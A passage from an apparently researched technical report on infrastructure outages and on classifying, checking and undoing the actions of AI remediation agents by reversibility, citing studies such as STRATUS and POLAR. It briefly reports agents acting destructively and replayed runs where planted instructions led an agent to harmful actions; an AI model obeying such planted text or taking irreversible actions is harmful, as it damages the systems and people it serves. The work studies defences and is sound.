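On 8 March 2023 a security update bypassed all of this. Datadog's machines still had an old automatic update channel switched on, which installed updates everywhere between 06:00 and 07:00 UTC (Lê-Quôc, 2023, *2023-03-08 Incident*). That morning it updated systemd, a set of basic components of the Linux operating system. The installation restarted the component that manages the network, which deleted routing rules it did not recognise. Another program, Cilium, had added those rules to direct each machine's traffic. More than 60% of Datadog's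 machines lost their network (Bernaille, 2023, *2023-03-08 Incident*).

Rolling back to the previous version of systemd would not have helped, even if the machines could have received it. That version also deleted unknown rules, but Datadog had never seen it do so because nothing had restarted systemd's network component on a running machine. Reinstalling the old version would have restarted the component again and left the rules missing. Restarting the whole machine did work, because during startup the network component runs before Cilium adds its rules. For the same reason, tests on new or freshly restarted machines would not have revealed the fault.

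The engineers needed time to find this out. They had lost their monitoring. They had also lost access to Kubernetes, the system that assigns programs to machines, because its controllers ran on machines with the same fault. The outage had also hit the regions that hosted Datadog's deployment and automation tools. But the cloud providers' own interfaces still worked, and on Google Cloud and Azure engineers could use them to restart machines that had lost their network connection.

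Engineers in the main European region had to restart machines in a particular order, according to Bernaille's account of the recovery (2023). They first restarted the machines that ran the top-level controllers, finishing by 08:45, and then those that hosted the controllers for everything else, finishing by 09:30. Only then could they restart the thousands of machines that ran Datadog's applications, which they did gradually to avoid overwhelming the controllers. They finished at 12:05, about six hours after the update began.

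On AWS, an automatic repair feature acted before staff did. It deleted machines that had lost their network and created new ones, replacing about 60% of the machines in Datadog's main US region by 08:00. Web services there came back quickly, so staff at first thought the AWS region was in better condition than the others. They later realised that the replacements had destroyed large amounts of data on local disks. Datadog could rebuild this data from other sources, so the deletions were compensable, but restarting the machines would have kept the data.

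Replacing the machines also caused delays. Tens of thousands of new machines had to register and get network connections, and AWS limits how often a customer can make such requests. In three large clusters, AWS rejected more than 99% of the requests for new network interfaces between 06:00 and 15:00. Later, the system that verifies new machines became unstable as Datadog added capacity to process its backlog, and it didn't recover until 19:00. Engineers took about 13 hours to restore most of the company's computing capacity. Lê-Quôc said 450 to 750 people responded, working in four shifts.

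### What would have prevented or shortened these outages

The table compares how much four defences would have helped in each case.

| Defence | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Facebook, 2021 | Datadog, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Would have confined the crashes to a small first group | Would have helped if engineers could run the command on one part of the backbone | Existed, but the update bypassed it |
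| Automatic return to the last working version | Would probably have ended the reboot loop | Might have restored the connections | No help, though an automatic restart would have worked |
| Two boot partitions | Would have helped only if each partition had its own channel file | No help | Would probably have avoided the fault |
| Independent repair channel | The recovery environment worked, but mostly by hand | Existed, but failed too | The cloud providers' interfaces worked |

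CrowdStrike would have gained most from releasing its rules in stages, as it already did with its code. Machines crashed at the next named-pipe event after they received the file, so a small first group would have revealed the fault almost at once. If the company with 10,000 machines had 1% of them in that group, it would have faced 25 hours of repairs instead of 2,500. A machine stuck in a reboot loop can't report an error, so a release system that only counts error reports might record the release as a success. The system should move to the next group only after the machines in the first report that they are still working.

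Staging delays protection, so security companies want to send out their rules quickly. A rule against an attack already under way might justify a shorter wait. But CrowdStrike meant the rules of 19 July to gather data on possible new techniques, so a few hours' delay would probably have done customers very little harm.

Datadog's case shows that staging protects only against changes that pass through it. The company had a careful process, but a forgotten channel bypassed it. Operators can look for such channels by listing everything that can change a machine, including the operating system's automatic updates and any security software that downloads its own rules. After the outage, Datadog disabled the old channel and audited its infrastructure for similar ones.

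A device can also return to the last working version by itself. When a new file arrives, the device keeps the old one and writes a note to disk that the new one is on trial. It deletes the note after running normally for perhaps ten minutes. If it crashes before then, the note is still there at the next startup, and the device loads the old file. If the sensor had worked this way, many of the 8.5 million machines might have crashed once, restarted and carried on without a technician.

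The length of the trial matters. CrowdStrike's driver crashed when it applied the new rule to a named-pipe event, not when it loaded the file, so the file would have passed a trial that ended as soon as it loaded. A fallback also creates a security risk, because a computer that crashes for an unrelated reason would lose its newest rules, and an attacker who could make it crash might do so to bring back older ones.

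Some network equipment has a timed version of this defence, which reverses a change unless an engineer confirms it within a set number of minutes. An engineer who has accidentally cut off their own connection can't confirm the change, so the equipment reverses it and the connection comes back. This would have suited Facebook's problem well, provided the feature covered the command that caused it.

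Keeping two boot partitions applies the same idea to a whole operating system. Many Android phones run from one copy of the system while an update is written to the other, then switch copies at the next restart. If the new copy fails to start after a few attempts, the phone goes back to the old one. The second copy takes up disk space, and every update needs a restart. At Datadog the restart would have been an advantage, since a machine that picks up the new systemd while starting never loses its rules. The method would have done little for CrowdStrike's customers if both copies read their channel files from the same shared storage, because both would have crashed.

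When these defences fail, operators need to reach the machine by a route that does not depend on what they are changing. Physical servers often contain a small second computer, with its own network connection, that can restart the main one or start it from another disk. Datadog's engineers had the equivalent in their cloud providers' interfaces, which worked regardless of the network settings inside each machine.

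An emergency route is independent of the normal one only if everything it relies on is independent too. Before changing the network, for example, engineers should check that they could still look up addresses, log in, run their tools and talk to each other if the network failed completely. The most convincing check is a drill in which they cut the normal route and try to repair something through the emergency route. They also have to guard the emergency route closely, because an attacker could use it to take control of the same machines.

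### Progress by late 2026

CrowdStrike made most of its changes within a few weeks. On 25 July 2024 it added the missing check of the list's length, and two days later it added a build-time check that compares the number of fields a rule type defines with the number the code supplies. It also began releasing new rules to successive groups of machines, pausing at each one to watch for problems, and let customers choose where and when to install them. These changes should prevent the same fault from recurring and limit how many machines a different fault can affect.

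All of this rests on CrowdStrike's own account from August 2024. None of the nine mitigations it lists would let the sensor return to an earlier channel file by itself after a crash. If a new kind of bad rule reached the first group of machines, the company could stop it from spreading, but machines already in a reboot loop would still need outside help.

Microsoft has worked on that outside help as part of its Windows Resiliency Initiative, launched in late 2024. The most relevant result is Quick Machine Recovery, which became generally available for Windows 11 in July 2025, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Updates Windows 11 with Faster Recovery, Redesigned Restart Screen* (2025). When a computer repeatedly fails to start, it enters the recovery environment, connects to the network and checks Windows Update for a repair. If there is one, the computer installs it and restarts.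 Patch My PC, a software vendor, explains that a security chip in the computer can unlock an encrypted disk for the recovery environment as long as the startup software is unchanged, so nobody has to type a recovery key.

This gives a crashed machine a second way to receive a rollback, but only after Microsoft has analysed crash reports, found the cause, and written and tested a fix. By default a computer looks for a repair only once. A machine that crashed at 04:15 on 19 July 2024, more than an hour before CrowdStrike withdrew its file, would have searched, found nothing and shown its user the older recovery options. Administrators can avoid this by setting machines to keep searching at intervals.

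They also have to turn the feature on. According to *Quick machine recovery*, Microsoft's guide for administrators, the search for online repairs is off by default on computers that an organisation manages, which are the most likely to run CrowdStrike's software. As of early 2026, the settings for turning it on through Intune, Microsoft's service for managing fleets of computers, did not yet take effect, although Microsoft expected to fix this in its March release. The guide lists only wired networks and Wi-Fi with an ordinary password as supported, so an office that identifies each laptop by a certificate would need cables or a separate network. Administrators can rehearse a recovery only on machines enrolled in an early testing programme, which makes it hard to run a drill on the computers their staff use.

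Point-in-time restore, which returns a Windows 11 computer to an earlier state, may let a computer recover from some failures without waiting for Microsoft to write a fix. It became generally available on 23 June 2026 (Vargas, 2026, *Point-in-time restore for Windows 11 is now generally available*). *Microsoft Announces General Availability of Point-in-Time Restore for Windows 11* (THE Journal, 2026) lists bad updates and faulty drivers among the problems the feature is meant to fix. It is closer to a true rollback than Quick Machine Recovery is, because it needs only a saved state, not a diagnosis.

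Microsoft is also trying to prevent security software from crashing Windows. Its *What's next* (2026) announced on 17 November that the Windows endpoint security platform was generally available. The platform lets security products monitor and block activity from outside the kernel, where an error is less likely to crash the computer. OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* lists CrowdStrike among the companies that have worked on it.

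According to IlSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11*, the platform's first version covers files, processes, the Windows registry and the system's internal objects, and security companies will not all give up their kernel drivers at once. A program outside the kernel can still freeze or apply a bad rule that blocks something important. Windows also has recovery mechanisms for when a product or rule on the platform disrupts startup, which would bring Windows closer to the on-device fallback that CrowdStrike's list lacked.

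If nothing else works, Microsoft's new Cloud rebuild can download and reinstall Windows on a computer that no longer starts. Cybernews' *Windows 11 Cloud Rebuild can restore unbootable PCs* reports that Microsoft is releasing it gradually. Tom's Hardware's *Windows 11 can now reinstall itself from the cloud* describes a preview in which the recovery environment can also reuse some of the computer's saved Wi-Fi connections, which could ease one of Quick Machine Recovery's limits. But the rebuild wipes the system drive, including any files stored only there. That may not matter on a shop till or an airport display, but on an employee's laptop, a technician who spends 15 minutes deleting one file may save work that the rebuild would destroy.

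## Deciding whether a remediation action is reversible

Before operators let an agent repair a production system, they have to decide which actions the agent could undo. A command's name is a poor guide to this. At Railway, for example, users could once recover a volume deleted from the dashboard but not one deleted through the API.

### Three requirements for an exact restoration

In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi, of Two Much Labs in Singapore, set out three requirements for exact restoration. A version history or a copy made before the action must contain the full prior state. The actor must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And people outside must not have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

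An action that fails any one of these conditions can't be exactly reversed. For example, if an agent changes a memory limit on a running server without recording the old value, it can change the limit again at any time, but it doesn't have the original value to restore.

If the agent removes its own permission to edit firewall rules, the audit log records exactly what the permission was, but only an administrator can grant it again. PocketOS was in a similar position when only Railway could access its recent backup.

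Suppose the agent wrongly announces on the public status page that customers have lost data. It can restore the previous text within a minute, but by then some customers have read the announcement, and a few may have started re-entering their records.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi build these requirements into five classes, each with a suggested policy for how freely an agent may act.

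| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent, within a declared boundary | Act |
| R1, restorable | A record of the prior state exists, the actor can write it back, and nobody outside the actor's control has observed the change | Act and report it afterwards |
| R2, compensable | A second action, at a limited cost that the actor can know in advance, produces a state that people accept as equivalent | Ask first, unless the cost fits a budget someone has already approved |
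| R3, hard to recover | Only a person, an outside process or open-ended work can bring the old state back; the class also takes in any change to access, credentials, availability or physical state | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | The action discloses something, destroys something unrecoverable or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act autonomously |

R1 corresponds to reversible actions, R2 to compensable actions and R4 to irreversible actions. R3 covers the cases between R2 and R4, where recovery is possible but the agent can't count on achieving it alone.

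The class describes an action that succeeds as requested, so it doesn't cover malfunctions. If an action has several effects, the worst one sets the class. An unknown tool counts as R4. A team can lower an action to R1 by saving the prior state first, provided the system confirms the copy before the agent acts. If the copy fails, the original class applies again. Saving a copy doesn't lower the class of a disclosure.

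Researchers disagree about how to classify sent messages. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) treats a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the message later. Their rule is right for a leaked password, which no correction can make secret again. It seems too strict for an outage notice that gives the wrong time, since most readers would accept a second notice.

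### Ten common remediation actions

Waghmare and Sufi rated software tools rather than the operations themselves. The table applies their criteria to ten actions that often end incidents. It lists each action's usual class first, then the conditions under which exceptions apply.

| Action | Class | Condition it depends on | Undo window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a program | R2 | Nothing important exists only in its memory; otherwise R4 | None, because the memory clears at once |
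| Scale up | R2 | The agent can remove the servers it added; R1 if the capacity was already paid for | Open, but the bill grows |
| Scale down | R2 | The removed servers held no unique data; otherwise R4 | Until someone else takes the released capacity |
| Drain traffic | R1 | The agent saved the old traffic shares, and the other sites have room; R3 if they overload | While the drained site stays running and up to date |
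| Revert configuration | R1 | The newer settings are saved, and both versions can read all the data | Until someone changes the settings again or a program writes incompatible data |
| Purge a cache | R2 | The database can carry the load while the cache refills; otherwise R3 | None, because the entries vanish at once |
| Change DNS | R2 | The agent keeps its access to the DNS system; otherwise R3 | The agent can restore the record at any time, but other computers use the wrong address until their copies expire |
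| Fail over a database | R2 | The standby had received every write; R3 if staff must merge two copies | A simple switch back is clean only until the new main database accepts a write |
| Rotate a credential | R3 | Every program that needs the new credential has it; otherwise some lose access | While the old credential remains valid |
| Delete a volume | R4 | R1 if the agent can cancel a delayed deletion itself; R3 if only the provider's staff can | 48 hours at Railway, but none if someone wipes the volume |

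Only two of the ten actions are normally R1, and both need something saved beforehand. Restarting a program permanently erases what it held in memory. In most services, this makes some requests fail, and users' programs send them again. If the program was holding unsaved work, the restart destroys it.

Purging a cache can set off a metastable failure if the database can't handle the full load. Scaling down can destroy data on local disks, as Datadog found when automation replaced its servers.

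A DNS change mildly fails the requirement about outsiders, because the agent can correct the record but not the copies that other computers keep for a set time. The harm is limited and known in advance, so the action is compensable. Shortening that time before the change reduces the harm.

The table departs from the published definition of R3 only in how it treats availability. Under a strict reading, the published definition also covers restarting, draining, scaling down and failing over, because these change availability, and the agent would need a person's approval for each. The table puts a change to availability in R3 only when the agent might be unable to end the disruption itself. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 combines recoveries that need a human with a blanket treatment of access and availability. The two need to be separated for incident response because almost every mitigation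 changes what is available to someone.

### The same command with different arguments

If a service runs on 10 servers, an agent can use the same command to scale it up, by setting the number to 12, or to switch it off, by setting the number to 0. Similarly, Atlassian's script deleted whole sites because it received the wrong identifiers.

Waghmare and Sufi therefore give each tool the class of its broadest effect and lower that class only for narrow forms they have recognised as safer. Checking that a command contains no dangerous words isn't enough, because a database query that starts with SELECT, the command for reading, can call a function that changes data. During their review, an AI assistant missed that a tool for searching a web page had an option to save the results to a file, and recommended R0 for it.

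The software has 58 rules for lowering a class, covering 40 tools, and it gave the expected answer in all 738 checks. But the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks confirm only that the software follows the rules, not whether the rules are right.

Whether an action is reversible also depends on circumstances outside the command, so labeling "close tab" as always reversible or always irreversible would be wrong in some cases. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's restore function. Unsaved text in a plain field came back in the Chromium and Firefox versions they tested but not in Safari, while text in a formatted editor was lost in all three.

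### Later writes make a clean undo destructive

An undo can erase work that other people have done since the action, even if it restores the original state exactly. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file, on four variants of the file. All three restored the file exactly when nobody else had changed it.

They then added an edit by a colleague in a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. A more cautious method, which restores the copy only if the file hasn't changed since the agent's edit, did nothing, which left both the colleague's work and the agent's mistake in place. The third method, a three-way merge, compares the original, the agent's version and the current file. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had edited the same line, the merge also stopped and left the decision to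 a person.

The documented undo for a Git commit steps back by one commit, so it can remove the wrong one. In one test, an agent made a commit and a contributor then added another. The undo removed the contributor's commit from the history and left the agent's in place, though the contributor's file was still on disk. In another test, the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work. The undo restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was pending, so the R1 label the researchers had given to committing holds only when no merge is under way.

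A test on SQLite, a small database, shows why comparing a system with its original state can mislead. The agent created a table, someone added a row to it, and the undo dropped the table. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check for exact restoration would have passed even though the new row was lost.

After an agent changed a value in SQLite, the safest undo in these tests was to restore the saved old value only if the row still held what the agent had written. This worked even when someone had since edited another row. When someone had edited the same row, the undo changed nothing, and the later edit survived. SQLite's own ROLLBACK command could not reverse the agent's change because the agent's tool had already committed it.

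The Git and SQLite tests covered six tools in 16 situations, each with two variants of the text. The researchers chose the situations to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often undos fail in general. The writers in the tests also took turns making changes. During an incident, several engineers and automated systems may change the same thing at once, and one of them could write between the agent's check and its undo.

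### Harm before the undo

A reversible action can cause harm that reversing it doesn't repair. Suppose an agent at the online shop with 50,000 orders a day drains traffic to a site that can't process it. The shop normally takes about 35 orders a minute. If staff notice after 20 minutes and restoring the old traffic shares takes one more, the shop has missed

50,000/1,440 × 21 ≈ 730 orders.

The traffic settings are back to what they were, but some customers have bought elsewhere. A quick undo would have helped only a little, because nearly all the harm occurred before anyone noticed. Limiting the drain to a tenth of the traffic would have reduced the loss much more.

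Some settings allow worse harm in less time. An agent that makes a private storage bucket public can restore the setting in seconds, but a stranger may already have copied the contents, and that disclosure is R4. Waghmare and Sufi therefore use reversibility alongside severity estimates and permission limits, not as a replacement for either.

### How far to trust the ratings

Waghmare and Sufi published a registry of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI models to software. AI helped draft the registry's ratings.

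| Class | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | 333 | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | 31 | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | 18 | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | 115 | 21.5% |

Most of the tools only read information. Of the 203 that change something, 31 (about 15%) are restorable and 115 are irreversible. If the draft ratings are right, an agent limited to R0 and R1 could read almost anything but change very little.

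Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools, and were higher for 67 and lower for six. He disagreed most about R1, the class that matters most for autonomy. The sample included all 31 R1 tools, and he kept only one there, moving 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. He agreed with 28 of the 34 R0 ratings and 30 of the 34 R4 ratings.

The review doesn't establish which ratings are correct. Sufi is one of the paper's two authors, and for 139 of the 148 tools he approved, in batches, ratings that an AI had proposed. The researchers say this is neither independent agreement nor a measure of accuracy. Many of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders might observe a change and who could perform the recovery, which are two of the three requirements. A tool's description seldom covers either point, so a team has to determine both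 for its own system.

Developers' own labels for their tools are not enough to decide whether an action is reversible. MCP, for example, lets a developer mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but not as compensable. When the researchers translated these labels into their own classes for 481 tools, 118 differed from the draft registry. For 61 of those, the difference would have changed whether the agent had to ask for approval. Judged against the draft registry, the labels were too lenient for 20 of the 61 and too strict for 41.

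A finer classification does not necessarily reduce requests for approval. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of agents doing office and customer-service work, and counted how often their rules would have required the agent to stop and ask for approval. In the 1,209 harmless runs, the rules would have led to 1,904 requests, about 1.6 per run, compared with 1,895 under a much simpler rule that requires approval for every change. The two counts were identical in five of the seven kinds of work, which suggests that these tasks included hardly any changes the agent could exactly restore.

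The other runs contained planted instructions meant to make the agent do harm. The researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks. Their rules would have stopped the agent before the harmful action in all 29, compared with 18 for the simple rule. All 11 additional cases depend on treating a web page fetch as a possible data leak rather than as ordinary reading.

The recordings came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a replay can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal. Neither benchmark includes server repair, where more actions might be restorable, such as reverting settings and draining traffic. The researchers conclude that their classes make assumptions about recovery explicit and testable, but they do not claim that using the classes reduces harm.

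### Origins in reinforcement learning

The idea that an agent should check whether it can return to its starting state before it acts comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Trial and error is slow if a person has to reset the equipment after every mistake. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained an agent to perform a task and, at the same time, to return to its starting position. Before each action, the part trained to return estimated how likely it was to get back after that action. If the estimate was too low, it blocked the action and took over.

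In a small grid with some squares the agent could never leave, raising the required estimate from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without making the task take longer. In a simulation of a running robot that could fall off a cliff, the method needed about a tenth as many resets as ordinary training. It still needed some because an agent that has not yet learned to return will sometimes fail to recognize a dead end. Such mistakes are tolerable in a simulator, but not in production, where an agent could delete a database while it is still learning.

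Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, found that a simple penalty for irreversibility has bad effects of its own. If the penalty depends only on whether the agent can get back, breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. They proposed measuring how many other states the agent has put out of reach:

penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0)

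The sum runs over all N possible states s. c is the current state, b is the baseline, and R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can reach s from x, on a scale from 0 to 1. With three vases, each whole or broken, there are eight states. After breaking one vase, the agent can no longer reach the four states in which it is whole, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. After breaking all three, it can no longer reach seven of the states, so the penalty is 7/8 = 0.875. The simple penalty would be 1 in both cases.

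The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. In a simulation by Krakovna and colleagues, a dish of sushi moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. An agent that used its starting state as the baseline took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would have been irreversible. A production system also changes constantly for legitimate reasons, so a remediation agent that tried to preserve the system's state from the start of an incident would have a reason to block new orders. The researchers avoided this problem by comparing each state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped its last action.

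They also preferred penalizing irreversible actions to banning them, because some tasks are worth an irreversible step, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. Their exact calculation compares all pairs of states, which is feasible only in tiny simulated worlds.

Later researchers tried to have agents learn reversibility from experience. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* explains that an agent normally lacks a good enough model of its surroundings to work out what it can undo. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) trained a program to put pairs of events in chronological order. If two events always occur in the same order, as when a glass is whole and then broken, something irreversible probably separates them.

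Applying the ordering test to incident records would be risky. A log may show no rollback of a change simply because nobody needed one. *Learning to Undo* (2025) raises other objections, including that the test looks only a fixed time ahead, so it can miss a return that takes longer, and that it uses one threshold for very different situations. The paper replaces the test with a running estimate of how often the agent has managed to return.

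### Rating a whole task

Zhai and colleagues apply the idea to a task instead of a single action. Their reversibility ratio is the share of an agent's tools that either change nothing or have an exact undo:

ρ = (tools that change nothing + reversible tools) / all tools.

The researchers tested their method on agents that used simulated tools to plan events, arrange travel or publish reports. Partway through, the user changed the request in a way that conflicted with something the agent had just done. The method goes back to just before the earliest conflicting action that the agent can't exactly reverse, compensates for that action and continues from there. A separate model scored the results from 1 to 5.

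| Reversibility ratio | Score with the researchers' method | Score if the agent knew the final request from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.70 | 3.89 |
| 0.75 | 3.06 | 3.83 |
| 0.50 | 2.84 | 3.52 |
| 0.25 | 2.92 | 3.36 |

The agent adapted almost perfectly when it could reverse everything. Its score dropped once some tools were only compensable, but a lower ratio did not steadily widen the gap between the two columns. Across all ratios, the method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, while undoing everything and starting again discarded 11.41 and produced nearly the same quality.

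The ratio is easy to calculate before an agent starts, but it can be high even when the set of tools is dangerous. The MCP registry scores (333 + 31)/536, or about 0.68, and more than nine-tenths of the tools counted in the numerator only read. An agent with 19 harmless tools and one tool that deletes volumes would score 0.95. Zhai and colleagues infer that a run of n steps will on average include at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable costs, but this holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. The ratio is more useful for comparing two versions of the same toolset, for example before and after a team adds a way to restore deleted volumes.

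### Looking for the way back before acting

STRATUS, the research system that moves deleted data to a backup volume, records its actions on a stack so that it can undo them in reverse order. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. A person first writes an ontology, here a catalogue of how the tools in one field relate to each other. It records which tool reverses another, which reverses itself under a stated condition, and which compensates for another with some loss. It also marks tools that permanently use something up or affect the outside world.

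When the agent proposes a change, POLAR searches the catalogue for a sequence of actions that would undo it, checks any conditions against the current data and scores each step. An exact inverse can score 1, and an irreversible step scores 0. A compensating step scores w(1 − l), where w is the author's confidence in the entry and l is the loss. With a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 10%, the score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80.

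Unlike a fixed class, this check takes the current data into account and lets an engineer read the proposed recovery and see which step is weakest. The catalogue can still be wrong, and somebody has to write one for every new set of tools.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. The gains were largest for weaker models at the airline, where one model's score rose from 0.35 to 0.46. At the shop, a stronger model's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR blocked 1,745 actions in all, and those at the shop were mostly returns, exchanges and cancellations, which customers may legitimately want.

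The search itself may not have produced the gains. When the researchers removed so much of the airline's catalogue that POLAR refused nearly every change, the average score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full catalogue. For that model, refusing almost everything worked about as well as searching for a recovery sequence. The task score also doesn't measure harm, so the experiment can't show how many blocked actions would have been mistakes. POLAR never carried out the recovery sequences it found, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

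## Limiting an agent to actions it can undo

Software around an agent can limit it to actions that can be undone, either by letting it try a repair and reversing whatever made things worse, or by accepting only a short list of commands. Both approaches require building an undo that works while people are using the service. Researchers built one for human operators more than twenty years ago.

### An e-mail server with an undo function

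In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) added an undo function to an e-mail server so that operators could experiment with a repair without risking a catastrophe. Studies at the time attributed roughly 20% to 50% of system outages to operators' mistakes.

Their method has three steps: rewind, repair and replay. Suppose an operator installs a faulty spam filter that throws away good mail. She rewinds the whole server, including its operating system, to a saved state from before the mistake. She then repairs the filter, or changes anything else she likes. Finally, the system replays every request that users and outside mail servers have made since the saved state, so the lost mail passes through the corrected filter and arrives. An ordinary restore from backup would have stopped after the first step and lost all the newer mail.

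Replay works only if the system has recorded what people asked for, not what the faulty server did about it, because copying the changed data forward would overwrite the repair. Brown and Patterson placed a proxy, a separate program, between the server and its users to log each request before the server handles it. If a user deletes a message, the log records that request and a permanent name for the message, because the server's own numbering may change after a repair.

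Rewinding a mail server cannot undo what users have already seen, and a message somebody read before a repair may be gone afterwards. The system compares what it originally showed each user with what the replay produces. If a message or folder has changed or vanished, it usually adds a note to the mailbox to apologise and explain. It does not report messages that newly appear, since few people mind receiving mail they should have had. If a user deleted a message after reading it and the repair changes its text, the system cancels the deletion so that the user can decide again whether to delete it.

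Mail that the server had wrongly rejected was harder to handle, because the sender may already have reacted by phoning or writing again. Once a sender has received a final failure notice, the system won't deliver the message during a replay. Brown and Patterson made this less common by delaying the final notice, typically for four hours. The sender immediately gets a provisional notice that delivery has failed and that the server will keep trying. An operator who corrects the fault during the delay can still undo the rejection and deliver the mail.

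In a test with 10,000 simulated users, the rewind took almost ten minutes, most of it spent copying files in a way that the operator could later reverse. The storage system's built-in restore took eight seconds but destroyed every later snapshot. The replay ran about 1.3 times as fast as requests arrived at peak load, so half an hour of peak traffic would take about 23 minutes to replay. In the meantime, users could read their mail but not change it, and new mail had to wait. A 120 GB disk could hold about three weeks of the log.

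Brown and Patterson had not yet tested whether the tool helped real operators. E-mail was also a simple service to support, since 13 kinds of request covered its most common uses. A remediation agent may work on dozens of services, each with different requests and different limits on what users would accept. In an earlier paper, *Rewind, Repair, Replay*, Brown and Patterson had already called it "non-trivial" to determine which changes a system can recover and which it can't.

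### How STRATUS decides to undo a repair

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lets a program decide when to roll back, a decision that Brown and Patterson's system leaves to a person. It has four agents. One detects failures and another diagnoses them, and neither can change the system. A third carries out repairs, and a fourth reverses the repairs that fail.

STRATUS judges a repair by a severity score for the state s of the system:

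μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

A is the number of active alerts, V is the number of broken service commitments (such as a promised response time), and L is the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive. If they are 1, 2 and 3, a service with six alerts, three broken commitments and one unhealthy machine scores 6 + 6 + 3 = 15. A complete crash has an infinite score.

The method assumes that only one agent can change the system at a time, that the undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that no plan contains more than K commands. This limit keeps each attempt short, and Chen and colleagues set K to 20.

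Each plan then runs like a database transaction. The repair agent records a checkpoint of the current state, executes the plan's commands in order, and recalculates the severity. If the system is still running and its severity is no higher than at the checkpoint, the agent commits the plan, keeping its changes. Otherwise it aborts the plan, the undo agent restores the checkpoint, and the repair agent can try something else from the same starting point.

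STRATUS records each change on a stack, along with the earlier state of whatever the agent changed. In one example, the agent deletes a pod, which is a running copy of a program, and then changes the settings of a service twice. STRATUS undoes the newest change first, so it restores the settings from between the two changes, then the original settings, and finally the pod. Undoing the changes in the order the agent made them would leave the service with the intermediate settings.

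Kubernetes, the platform STRATUS works on, makes actions easier to undo. Operators describe the state they want, and Kubernetes keeps adjusting the system until it matches, so restoring the old description is often enough. However, a recreated pod lacks whatever the deleted one held in memory. STRATUS rejects commands for which it has no undo.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with a failed software update. The agent shuts down every copy of a service, installs a bad version and starts three copies of it. Severity starts at 15, rises to 24 and reaches 30 by the end. Because 30 is more than 15, the agent aborts, the undo agent restores the old version and severity returns to 15.

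In a second example, the new version is good, and severity rises from 15 to 22 and then falls to 11. A rule that stopped the agent at the first rise would have prevented this repair too. STRATUS therefore compares severity only at the start and end of a plan.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, severity never exceeds its initial value in any state that the other agents can see. A committed plan leaves severity the same or lower, and an aborted plan restores it to its value before the plan began, so no sequence of plans can raise it. They call this property transactional no-regression.

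### What the guarantee leaves out

The 24 and the 30 are hidden only from the other agents. Users still experience them, and the undo doesn't repair the harm done in the meantime. If the failed update stopped all orders at the online shop for six minutes, the shop would miss about 208 orders. STRATUS allows up to nine retries, so if nine plans failed this way before a tenth succeeded, the shop would miss almost 1,900. The limit of 20 commands does little to prevent this, because a single command can stop a service.

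The proof also depends on the undo being exact. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact undo is still hard in practice, especially for applications' own data and for effects on outside systems, and that their rules for blocking destructive commands may miss some. If the undo restores only part of the earlier state, the proof no longer shows that severity returns to 15.

STRATUS's lock applies only to its own agents, so an engineer or an automatic scaling tool could easily break the one-writer rule by changing the same service between the checkpoint and the undo. Restoring the checkpoint might then erase that change, just as restoring a saved file erased a colleague's paragraph in Waghmare and Sufi's tests.

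A low severity score can also be misleading. If a command deletes customer records without triggering an alert, the score does not rise, and STRATUS keeps the change. This is realistic, since Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm while a script deleted 883 sites. The weights can also make the score misleading. With those above, a plan that clears four alerts but breaks one more service commitment lowers the score by two, even if customers would have preferred the alerts.

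### How much undo helped in tests

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab, a benchmark in which agents try to fix simulated failures in cloud services. They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. All three versions in the table used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved, of 13 | Average time per problem | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
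| Undo and retry | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |
| Retry without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |

Retrying helped little unless the agent first undid its failed attempt. Without the undo, each new plan had to deal with both the original fault and whatever the last plan had broken, and extra attempts solved only one more problem. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the gap between nine and three is large.

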